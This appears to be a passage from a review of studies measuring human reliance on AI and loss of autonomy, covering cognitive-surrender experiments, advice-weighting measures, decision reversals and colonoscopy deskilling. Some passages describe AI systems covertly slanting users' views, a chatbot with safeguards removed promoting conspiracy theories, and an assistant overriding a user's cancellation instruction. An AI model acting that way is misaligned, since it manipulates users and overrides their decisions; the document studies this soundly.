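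Velez and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't use questionnaires. Outside auditors would regularly send a chatbot the same prompts and look for new political slants, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in its answers. This would reveal an attempt to influence people even if no user had noticed it, but not whether the attempt had worked.

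## Following wrong answers: measures of reliance

Users of a slanted writing assistant may not realise that it is influencing them, but someone who copies a chatbot's answer knows where it came from. The worry about this kind of reliance is that people stop judging whether the answer is good.

Researchers usually study reliance by having an AI give wrong answers, because someone who gives the same correct answer as the AI may have worked it out themselves. Matching a wrong answer is stronger evidence of copying, though the person may have made the same mistake on their own.

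### The cognitive surrender experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran the best-known experiments of this kind at the Wharton School, with 1,372 participants. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to handing over a task strategically, as people do with a calculator.

Participants tried to solve seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the original test's most famous puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

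The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It included a short explanation with each answer.

| | Worked alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
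| Followed its answer, if they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly, whether or not they consulted it | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure covers only the puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot, but the press reported it without that condition. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. Participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, so they followed it on about 42% of those for which it had a wrong answer ready.

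People who used the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those who worked alone, averaging 77% compared with 65%. Because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, their overall accuracy was about 51%, 5 points higher than that of people who worked alone. Confidence rose by more than twice as much as accuracy. Confidence was also not detectably lower among people whose chatbot had been wrong more often.

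In the third experiment, a random half of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 58% of the time, compared with 80% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%). Shaw and Nave gave the same participants both the money and the feedback, so we can't tell which mattered.

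### Followers who would have been wrong anyway

People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, so some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer without it. Shaw and Nave didn't record what people thought before they consulted the chatbot, but they randomly assigned access to it, so we can roughly estimate how many would have given that answer anyway.

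When the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, accuracy was 14.3 points lower than among people working alone. If this drop came only from the 52.8% of cases in which people consulted it, the effect in those cases was

14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

So out of every 100 times that people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 times but got only about 27 fewer answers right than they would have alone. That is still a large effect, because if they would have got about 46 right alone, like the people without a chatbot, the wrong advice more than halved their number of correct answers.

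A similar comparison casts doubt on how much money and feedback protected people from the chatbot's wrong answers. In the third experiment, everyone attempted one puzzle without the chatbot. Those with money and feedback got it right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the control group. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, the two groups were right 46% and 31% of the time. Wrong advice therefore seems to have reduced each group's correct answers by a little over a quarter. People with money and feedback may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they were better at the puzzles, rather than because they were more sceptical of the chatbot. These estimates are imprecise because they depend on a single unaided puzzle per person.

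### Three measures of reliance

The simplest measure is the rate of following, or how often people give the AI's answer. It counts people as relying on the AI even when they would have given the same answer on their own. To avoid this, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only cases in which the AI disagrees with the person's own earlier answer.

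The second measure is how much more often people follow right advice than wrong advice. In the first Wharton experiment, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80%, a difference of 13 points. In the third, the difference was about 8 points for the control group and 35 for those with money and feedback. People who accept everything score zero, as do people who reject everything, so the measure reflects how well people tell good advice from bad and is more relevant to competence than the rate of following. But it also depends on how tempting the errors are. With a 30-second limit in the second Wharton experiment, people followed wrong answers about as often as right ones (72% and 67%), perhaps because the wrong ones matched their first guess.

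For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a man thinks his old car is worth £6,000. A chatbot values it at £8,000, and he decides to ask for £6,500. He moved £500 of the £2,000 difference, so the weight of advice is 500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the chatbot, and a weight of 1 would mean he adopted its figure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, even when averaging it with their own would have been more accurate.

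A high weight can be sensible. If the man's valuations are typically off by £2,000 and the chatbot's by £1,000, and their errors are unrelated and as likely to be too high as too low, the most accurate mixture gives the chatbot a weight of

2,000² ÷ (2,000² + 1,000²) = 0.8.

The formula becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the chatbot had said £6,010 and he had settled on £6,100, the weight would be 10. As with shifts in opinion, a group average can also hide large differences between people.

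A more serious limitation for measuring autonomy is that participants have to make an estimate before they see the advice. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) argues that delegating mental work is a concern when it replaces forming a view of one's own. An experiment that makes all participants form a view first can't detect whether they would have done so otherwise.

### When it is best to follow every answer

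Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a woman answers 60% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, we would expect:

| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 54 | 36 |
| AI is wrong | 6 | 4 |

They disagree on 42 questions, and the AI is right on 36 of these. If she can't tell which six the AI got wrong, she does best by following it every time, which gets her 90 right answers. If she followed it in a random half of their disagreements, she would get only 75.

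*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses a common definition of overreliance as accepting an incorrect AI recommendation. By that definition, someone who always follows the AI overrelies every time it is wrong, even if any other policy available to her would make her wrong more often. It is fairer to judge her by what she could have known when she decided.

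Guo and colleagues do this by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker. Their baseline is the score from always following either the AI or the person, whichever is better overall, here 90. Their benchmark is the best score someone could reach by using all the available information to decide when to follow the AI. If the woman could recognise all six exceptions, the benchmark would be 96. If nothing distinguished them from the other disagreements, it would stay at 90.

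They then divide any shortfall from the benchmark into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and a loss from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the exceptions are recognisable and the woman follows the AI in 36 of the 42 disagreements, but picks the 36 at random. She follows it the ideal number of times but gets only about 86 answers right, fewer than if she had followed it every time.

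Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. In another, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall from the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The main calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows more than anyone could, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

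On average, the Wharton participants would also have done slightly better by copying every chatbot answer than by working alone. The chatbot was right about half the time, while people working alone were right 46% of the time.

A person can rely heavily on an AI without losing autonomy. If she wants correct answers and follows the AI because it is usually right, she is acting on her own judgment about whom to trust, as she does when she takes medicine her doctor prescribes. But this only holds for questions that have a correct answer she wants to know. There is no answer key for whether she should leave her job or how much she should value privacy. If she followed every suggestion about those, an accuracy benchmark couldn't show whether she was still living by her own values.

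### Planted errors and small stakes

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following AI advice is usually rational, so it is hard to interpret as a loss of autonomy. They tried to avoid this problem by using advice that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could consult a language model that the researchers knew would usually make something up.

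Without AI or money at stake, participants declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, compared with between 1% and 6% with AI. The share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but participants didn't know how unreliable. The researchers never showed them the model's name, and several leading models often got all but the hardest of these questions right, so people used to good chatbots had some reason to expect good answers.

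In some conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore raised their expected earnings whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants with AI rated their confidence at 74 on average, so answering was usually a reasonable choice given what they believed. Their mistake was trusting this chatbot so much, which the researchers had set them up to do.

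Planted errors also make checking seem more worthwhile than it normally is. If checking an answer takes two minutes, someone who checks everything finds an error every four minutes when half the answers are wrong, but only every hundred minutes when one in fifty is wrong. People may therefore check less in ordinary use and follow a larger share of the wrong answers, although there will be far fewer of them. The Wharton figure of 80% could be too low or too high for everyday life.

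Low stakes probably increase reliance. In the fourth film experiment, which reminded participants of the payments before every question, those who could lose money consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who could not. They also declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 2%. These differences are small, but the stake was only 10 cents, and nobody has shown how much people would rely on the AI if they could lose their jobs over a wrong answer.

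### Asking workers how much they think

Surveys can cover real work with real consequences. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. They gave 936 examples of such use and reported, for each one, whether they had thought critically and whether various kinds of thinking had taken more or less effort than without AI.

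Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They reported less effort for each kind of thinking in most examples, from 55% of examples for evaluating and checking to 79% for organising and summarising ideas. Each extra point of confidence that the AI could do a task, on a five-point scale, went with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Confidence in their own ability to do the task went with slightly more critical thinking.

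Lee and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish that trusting AI makes people think less. People may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. One participant who wanted a passage to sound more professional said critical thinking "didn't feel relevant", which seems reasonable for that task.

Less effort is also ambiguous, because someone may have done the same thinking with better support, handed the thinking over to the AI, or done less of it. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused an easier task with less critical thinking. The survey's only baseline was participants' own impression of how hard the work would have been without AI.

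The written answers show that some workers adjust their reliance to the stakes. A pharmacist double-checked a document for her professional review because errors might get her suspended. But a sales representative who risked losing their job if they missed a daily quota said there wasn't much room to ponder the results. High stakes can discourage checking if an employer rewards speed. In that case, the loss of autonomy may come from the employer's targets as much as from the AI.

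Lee and colleagues also observe that someone who uses AI output unchanged may have thought carefully before accepting it. This is a problem for most measures of reliance, because a record of the final answer can't show whether the person did so.

### Whether people can still check, choose and stop

To show that reliance on an AI has reduced someone's autonomy, researchers would need to find out whether she can still check its answers. They could give her a batch of answers with a realistic number of errors and pay her well for each error she finds. If she finds them, she was able to check the AI's earlier answers but unwilling to. Testing whether this ability fades with long use is a separate task that requires taking the AI away.

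They would also need to know whether she chose to delegate. Using an answer doesn't show this, because people also adopt answers they never asked for. In the last film experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, and when no money was at stake, the share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1%. The drop was about as large when people had to request the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) mentions earlier research that identified a group of "over-reliers", who made less effort when using AI and felt less agency and choice. Researchers could ask people beforehand what they want to delegate. A programmer might want an assistant to write her tests but not her security code. If she later accepted its security code without reading it, she would be departing from her own plan.

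Finally, researchers could test whether people stop following an AI that gets worse. In the earlier example, the woman should follow an AI that is right 90% of the time, but use her own judgment if its accuracy falls below hers, which is 60%. An experiment could secretly lower the AI's accuracy to 40% partway through, while telling her after each question whether it had been right, since she might otherwise have no way of noticing the change.

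When an AI becomes less accurate, the fair benchmark for how long a person takes to stop following it is how quickly an attentive person could notice the change from the same feedback. Someone who has seen 500 mostly correct answers will reasonably take longer to stop trusting an AI than someone who has seen five. If a person kept following the AI long after the decline was clear, this would be much better evidence of lost competence than a high rate of following its answers.

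## Reversed decisions: giving up one's own judgment, and taking it back

In studies of decision reversal, people usually write down an answer before they consult the AI, which gives each person their own baseline. Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot without writing down an answer first.

A reversed decision may be a sign that a person has lost autonomy or kept it, depending on whether they moved towards the AI's advice or away from it. A doctor who drops her diagnosis because a program disagrees has given up her own judgment. A man who takes a chatbot's advice to sell his car, then cancels the sale when he learns that the chatbot was promoting a dealer, has taken his judgment back.

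### Recording the first decision

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, set out a way to measure reversals towards the AI. Each person makes a decision alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. Only cases in which the advice contradicts the first decision count, as in Guo and colleagues' method. These cases give two rates:

- how often people who were wrong at first adopt correct advice;
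- how often people who were right at first resist wrong advice.

Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture. She is right on 70 of them, the AI is right on 80, and their errors are unrelated.

| Her first decision | AI's advice | Cases | Her final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | Right in all 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | Switches in 18, stays wrong in 6 |
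| Right | Wrong | 14 | Stays right in 7, switches in 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Wrong in all 6 |

She adopts correct advice in 18 of 24 cases (75%) and rejects wrong advice in 7 of 14 (50%). She finishes with 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 right answers, 11 more than she got alone and one more than the AI. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together beat either of them alone, so she narrowly meets that standard, even though she gives up half of her correct judgments when the AI's advice contradicts them.

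Still, she shows some ability to tell good advice from bad, because she switches more often when the advice is right (75%) than when it is wrong (50%).

Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI would be right on only half of them. Participants who saw the advice alone adopted it 29.6% of the time when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they resisted its advice 71.9% of the time and gave in 28.1% of the time. Because they accepted correct and wrong advice at similar rates, they seem to have been reluctant to switch at all, rather than good at spotting the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

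Other participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI's prediction. They adopted correct advice 38.9% of the time and gave in to wrong advice 30.5%, so they were slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong, although the rise in adoption was only borderline significant. Explanations can also make people more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it is correct. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, people adopted correct advice more often when explanations included examples, but they also resisted wrong advice less often. Both estimates were imprecise.

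Dropping a correct judgment looks more like lost competence than copying an answer does, because the person already had the right answer. But she may not have had good reasons for it. A blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and someone who abandons a lucky guess gives up very little. Schemmer and colleagues asked people how confident they were, but their two rates don't distinguish guesses from firm convictions.

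Researchers haven't settled on names for these outcomes either. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, adopting correct advice after a wrong first answer is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Research on whether the measures are valid across fields is also limited, according to the review.

The design also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Someone who has just committed to an answer has already thought about the question and may be reluctant to change her mind. Schemmer and colleagues cite evidence that deciding alone first can reduce overreliance, and they suspect that doing so made their participants too unwilling to accept correct advice. People who see the AI's answer straight away, as most chatbot users do, may therefore defer to it more often than these experiments suggest.

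### Pathologists and the 25% line

Researchers can weaken the influence of a person's first answer by giving them time to forget it. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with the help of a real AI program, which was very accurate on about half of them. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it and the true percentage were both at least 25% or both below it.

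The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67 cases, they switched to agree with the program after disagreeing with it on their own. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct assessment in the other 38. The researchers calculated a rate of automation bias, or uncritical acceptance of a machine's output, of 38 ÷ 560, or about 7%. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a longer paper by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), reports the same figure, but it reanalyses data from the same 28 experts and so isn't a second confirmation. It also cites an earlier review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties.

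The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the program was right, so the pathologists must have given in more than 7% of the time when they were at first right and the program was wrong. The doctor with the X-rays also abandoned 7 correct decisions in 100 cases, but she gave in half the time when she was right and the advice was wrong. If, for example, the program was on the wrong side of the line for 4 of the 20 images, and the pathologists were at first right about three-quarters of the time on those, they had 84 chances to resist wrong advice and gave in on 38 of them, or 45%.

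The program may not have caused all 38 reversals. Experts vary widely in estimates of this kind, and the same person might well say 27% one day and 23% two weeks later. No group estimated twice without the AI, so we don't know how many correct assessments would have crossed the threshold anyway. A repeat round without AI would be easy to add to any study with this design.

The program also made the experts more accurate overall, reducing their average error from about 14 percentage points to 12, even though the reversals at the 25% line did slightly more harm than good. Half of the images had a 10-second countdown, which didn't increase the number of harmful reversals (19 with it and 19 without). In those cases, the estimates were off by 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

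Experts with more years of experience moved less towards the program's estimates. This fits the idea that competence protects people from wrong advice, but Rosbach and colleagues note that it may also lead experienced people to ignore correct advice.

### Hiring with a biased AI

Researchers don't need participants to make a first decision if they randomly give some people advice and others none. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, describe their experiment, in which more than 500 people chose candidates for 16 occupations. Some had no AI, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates by race in some conditions.

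Without AI, participants chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time and mostly non-white candidates 50.7% of the time. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates, they chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time. The biased recommendations therefore changed at least 40 of every 100 decisions, but it isn't possible to tell which ones.

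Wilson and Caliskan regard this as a serious threat to autonomy because they assume that people without AI draw on their own beliefs and values. That assumption may be too strong. Their description of the unbiased AI suggests that the candidates were equally qualified, in which case an even split may just mean that participants had no preference. Someone who uses a recommendation to choose between two applicants they consider equally good hasn't given up a judgment.

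She might still be appalled to learn that the tie-breaker was race. That would be a loss of authenticity much like that of the fair-minded hiring manager in Buijsman and colleagues' example. To find out how many participants would feel this way, the researchers would have to show them the pattern in the recommendations and let them choose again.

### An action reversed without a change of mind

An AI system can reverse what a person does without changing what she wants. Yang (2026), *When History Overrides Intent*, reports an experiment with 360 participants on what happens when an assistant lets a user's past conversations override her current instruction. In one condition, the instruction was to cancel, but the assistant wrote a letter asking for a suspension. Three-quarters of participants sent it, including 11 who said they still intended to cancel.

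Those 11 people acted against their own decision, so they lost some autonomy by almost any account, though only over one letter. A survey comparing their intentions before and after would have shown no change. The other senders are harder to classify, because they may have come to prefer a suspension or may have adjusted their stated intention to fit the letter they had sent. Studies of AI assistants that act for people therefore need to record the instruction, the action and the person's final intention separately.

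### Following advice about one's own life

Most personal decisions have no known correct answer, so researchers can't count correct and incorrect reversals. They can ask whether people acted on the advice and how things turned out. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,302 British adults. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

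Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies. Giving the chatbot access to personal information about the user raised the share in the personal advice group from 73.6% to 77.7%. More than 60% of people reported following the advice even when it was high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

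Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't adjust their reliance to the stakes, but the advice in their study seems to have been reasonable. The researchers filtered out harmful replies, and even before filtering, only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages might have contained harmful advice. People have at least as much reason to follow good advice on a serious problem as on a trivial one.

The 75.6% also doesn't measure how many people reversed a decision, because nobody recorded what participants had planned to do before the conversation. If a woman already meant to see her doctor and the chatbot told her to, she counts as having followed its advice. The control group doesn't solve this, since its members were following different advice. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests they weren't only carrying out existing plans. But this is a correlation,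 and all the figures depend on people's own reports.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. When asked on a five-point scale whether the advice had made them feel better, people who followed it answered about one point higher than people who didn't. This was equally true of advice about hobbies.

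We can learn little about regret from these results. Someone who leaves a bad marriage can be miserable for months without ever wishing they had stayed, and someone can be cheerful in a career that a chatbot talked them into. Some people express regret in later chats, but others may regret a decision without telling the chatbot. Researchers could ask people more directly whether they would make the same decision again, knowing what they now know about the advice and how the chatbot arrived at it.

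### Beliefs that a correction undid

The experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues include a reversal away from the AI's position. After a chatbot had argued for a theory, participants read that the chatbot might have used false information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full record of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim.

| Version of GPT-4o that argued for the theory | Rise in belief | Fall after the correction | Final belief compared with the start |
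|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 19.2 points | 5.8 points lower |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 15.4 points | 3.2 points lower |

People could drop a false belief within minutes of acquiring it, which is good news. But their belief fell below where it began, so the correction did more than remove the first chatbot's influence. It was persuasive in its own right. Some participants may have taken back their own judgment, while others may have deferred to the second chatbot much as they had to the first.

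Participants rated their belief only after both the written notice and the second conversation, so the effects of the two can't be separated. They had also just confirmed that they understood they had probably been exposed to false claims, which made it awkward to say they still believed them. The experiments recruited only people who were unsure about their theory, so few had a long-held position to defend.

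In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the corrective conversation to everyone, including people whom a chatbot had argued out of a conspiracy theory. Those people's belief in the theory stayed lower. This is the pattern we would hope for, in which scrutiny reverses opinions based on fabrications but not those based on sound evidence. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chatbot that rebuts false claims will rarely push anyone back towards a conspiracy theory.

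### A disclosure test

These experiments suggest a way to ask people Christman's question directly. Researchers would tell participants truthfully how a system had influenced them, show them their earlier answers and let them revise their current ones. If many people returned to their old view after learning how they had acquired the new one, that would be evidence that they didn't accept the influence.

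People also change their minds when given time to reconsider, and persuasive effects fade. The disclosure group therefore needs a comparison group that has the same conversation, followed by a neutral pause of the same length and the same invitation to revise.

Disclosure can also persuade. "This chatbot had instructions to argue against the tax" invites people to suspect that the case against the tax is weak, whether or not it is. To measure this, researchers could give the same disclosure to people who never had the conversation. With invented numbers on a 100-point scale, the results might be:

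| Persuasive conversation | Next step | Before revising | After revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Disclosure | 60 | 53 |
| Yes | Neutral pause | 60 | 58 |
| No | Disclosure | 50 | 48 |
| No | Neutral pause | 50 | 50 |

The conversation with the chatbot raised opinions by 10 points. Among people who had the conversation, disclosure lowered opinions by 7 points and the pause lowered them by 2, a difference of 5. Disclosure also lowered opinions by 2 points among people who had never talked to the chatbot. Subtracting those 2 points leaves 3, so people gave up 30% of the original shift because of how it had come about.

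Disclosing that a chatbot concealed its aim tells someone something about how her opinion arose. Disclosing that its figures were false also gives her new evidence about the issue, so changing her mind in response is ordinary learning. Costello and colleagues' correction combined the two disclosures, and an experiment could assign them separately.

A harder problem is that people defend choices they have already made. Reversing a choice means admitting that a machine fooled them, so some will stand by an opinion they would never have accepted in advance. This may be partly why an explanation afterwards didn't undo the effect of the biased writing assistants that Dolan describes. Checking whether people reverse their decisions will therefore tend to miss losses of autonomy. Researchers could reduce the embarrassment by collecting revised answers privately and asking everyone to choose again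 instead of asking whether they want to undo their choice. They could also ask participants whether they would let the same system advise them in the same way next month, because participants can refuse without admitting a mistake.

Recording a first answer also causes problems here. Giving it may make people harder to influence, and seeing it later may nudge them back towards it because they like to appear consistent. Researchers could ask only a random half of participants for a first answer. If the chatbot moved opinions by 10 points among those who hadn't given one and by 6 among those who had, giving a first answer would have reduced the chatbot's effect by 4 points.

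Researchers should try the test on clear cases before using it on doubtful ones. If it works, a truthful disclosure should change few minds after a balanced and accurate account, and many after one built on invented evidence.

Even a valid test would work only where somebody can describe the influence and people can still act on what they learn. Someone who resigned on a chatbot's advice may not be able to get the job back, so not reversing the decision doesn't mean she endorses it. Researchers who write a chatbot's hidden instructions can tell participants exactly what it was doing, but nobody could give a user such an exact account of ten years of recommendations.

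## Experienced doctors working without AI after getting used to it

Measures of reliance and decision reversal record what people do while an AI advises them. To find out whether people have lost competence, researchers have to measure how well they do without it, preferably after months of ordinary use. The best-known study of this kind is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer.

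### A fall from 28.4% to 22.4%

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced a program that marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

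The study's main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more bowel cancer. But the rate also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas.

The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, in which the program switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. Doctors who were getting used to AI therefore still did many colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI was introduced, to give doctors time to learn the system.

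| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | – |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres.

### What else changed that winter

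The main result compares the months before the program was introduced with the months after, and the random assignment doesn't make those two periods comparable. It only makes the AI days and AI-free days within the later period comparable with each other.

Patients in the later period were younger (median age 59 instead of 62) and more often male (45% instead of 38%). Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so these changes should have had opposite effects on the detection rate. Across both periods, doctors found adenomas in 30.2% of men and 22.6% of women, so the larger share of men should have raised the rate by roughly half a point. The rate was 35.6% among patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% among younger ones. For age alone to explain a 6-point fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by almost 30 points, which seems unlikely when the median age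 fell by only 3 years. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result.

Unrecorded differences between patients are more worrying. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The study included 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. People who had been waiting may have been at lower risk than those seen promptly. The researchers didn't know why 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

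The results from AI days also give some reason to suspect that the patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. If the Polish doctors and their patients had stayed the same, detection with AI should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had managed without AI a few months earlier. Healthier patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors working without AI in those trials had also got worse. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could also be due to chance.

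The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, as the detection rate did, but the drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.071). This is only weak evidence against the main result, because a few patients with many adenomas make the average noisy. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average hardly changed (1.91 before and 1.92 after). If doctors had been overlooking adenomas at random, they would have found fewer in these patients too. The steady average therefore fits a change in the mix of patients slightly better, although the estimate is uncertain by about 0.35 either way.

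The doctors didn't find advanced adenomas, which are large or otherwise more dangerous, any less often. If they were missing more adenomas, they were probably missing mostly small ones. But advanced adenomas are so uncommon that the confidence interval allows for a fall or a rise of about half in their detection rate.

Detection rates fell most among the doctors who had the highest rates before AI was introduced. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the centres with the highest rates also had the largest falls. Some of those high rates may have been due to luck that didn't last (regression to the mean). That could explain why the best performers fell most, but not why the average fell, because the date AI arrived, rather than the detection rate, determined the baseline period.

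### Three years in Yokohama

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 53 doctors from 2021 to 2023 and matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference summary of the same study, reported a detection rate of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without it.

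To look for deskilling, the researchers kept a running score of doctors' work without AI. The score moved one way when a doctor found an adenoma and the other way when the doctor found none, so a steady drift would indicate improvement or decline. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before AI was introduced kept getting better without it, and the others didn't change noticeably.

The Polish doctors' average rate had also been above 25%, so the two studies do seem to conflict. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), says the Polish decline was especially large among less experienced doctors, but the Polish study included only experienced ones. The difference in the studies' lengths may explain the conflict better, if doctors slacken at first and adjust later.

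The Japanese study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. People tend to improve over three years anyway, so ordinary learning could hide a modest loss of skill. The editorial also points out that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, accept that the Japanese results are reassuring about deskilling. But they suspect that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones, because doctors found more large adenomas and cancers when AI was off. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) confirms that high-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, made up 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. For invasive cancers, the figures were 1.8% and 0.7%.

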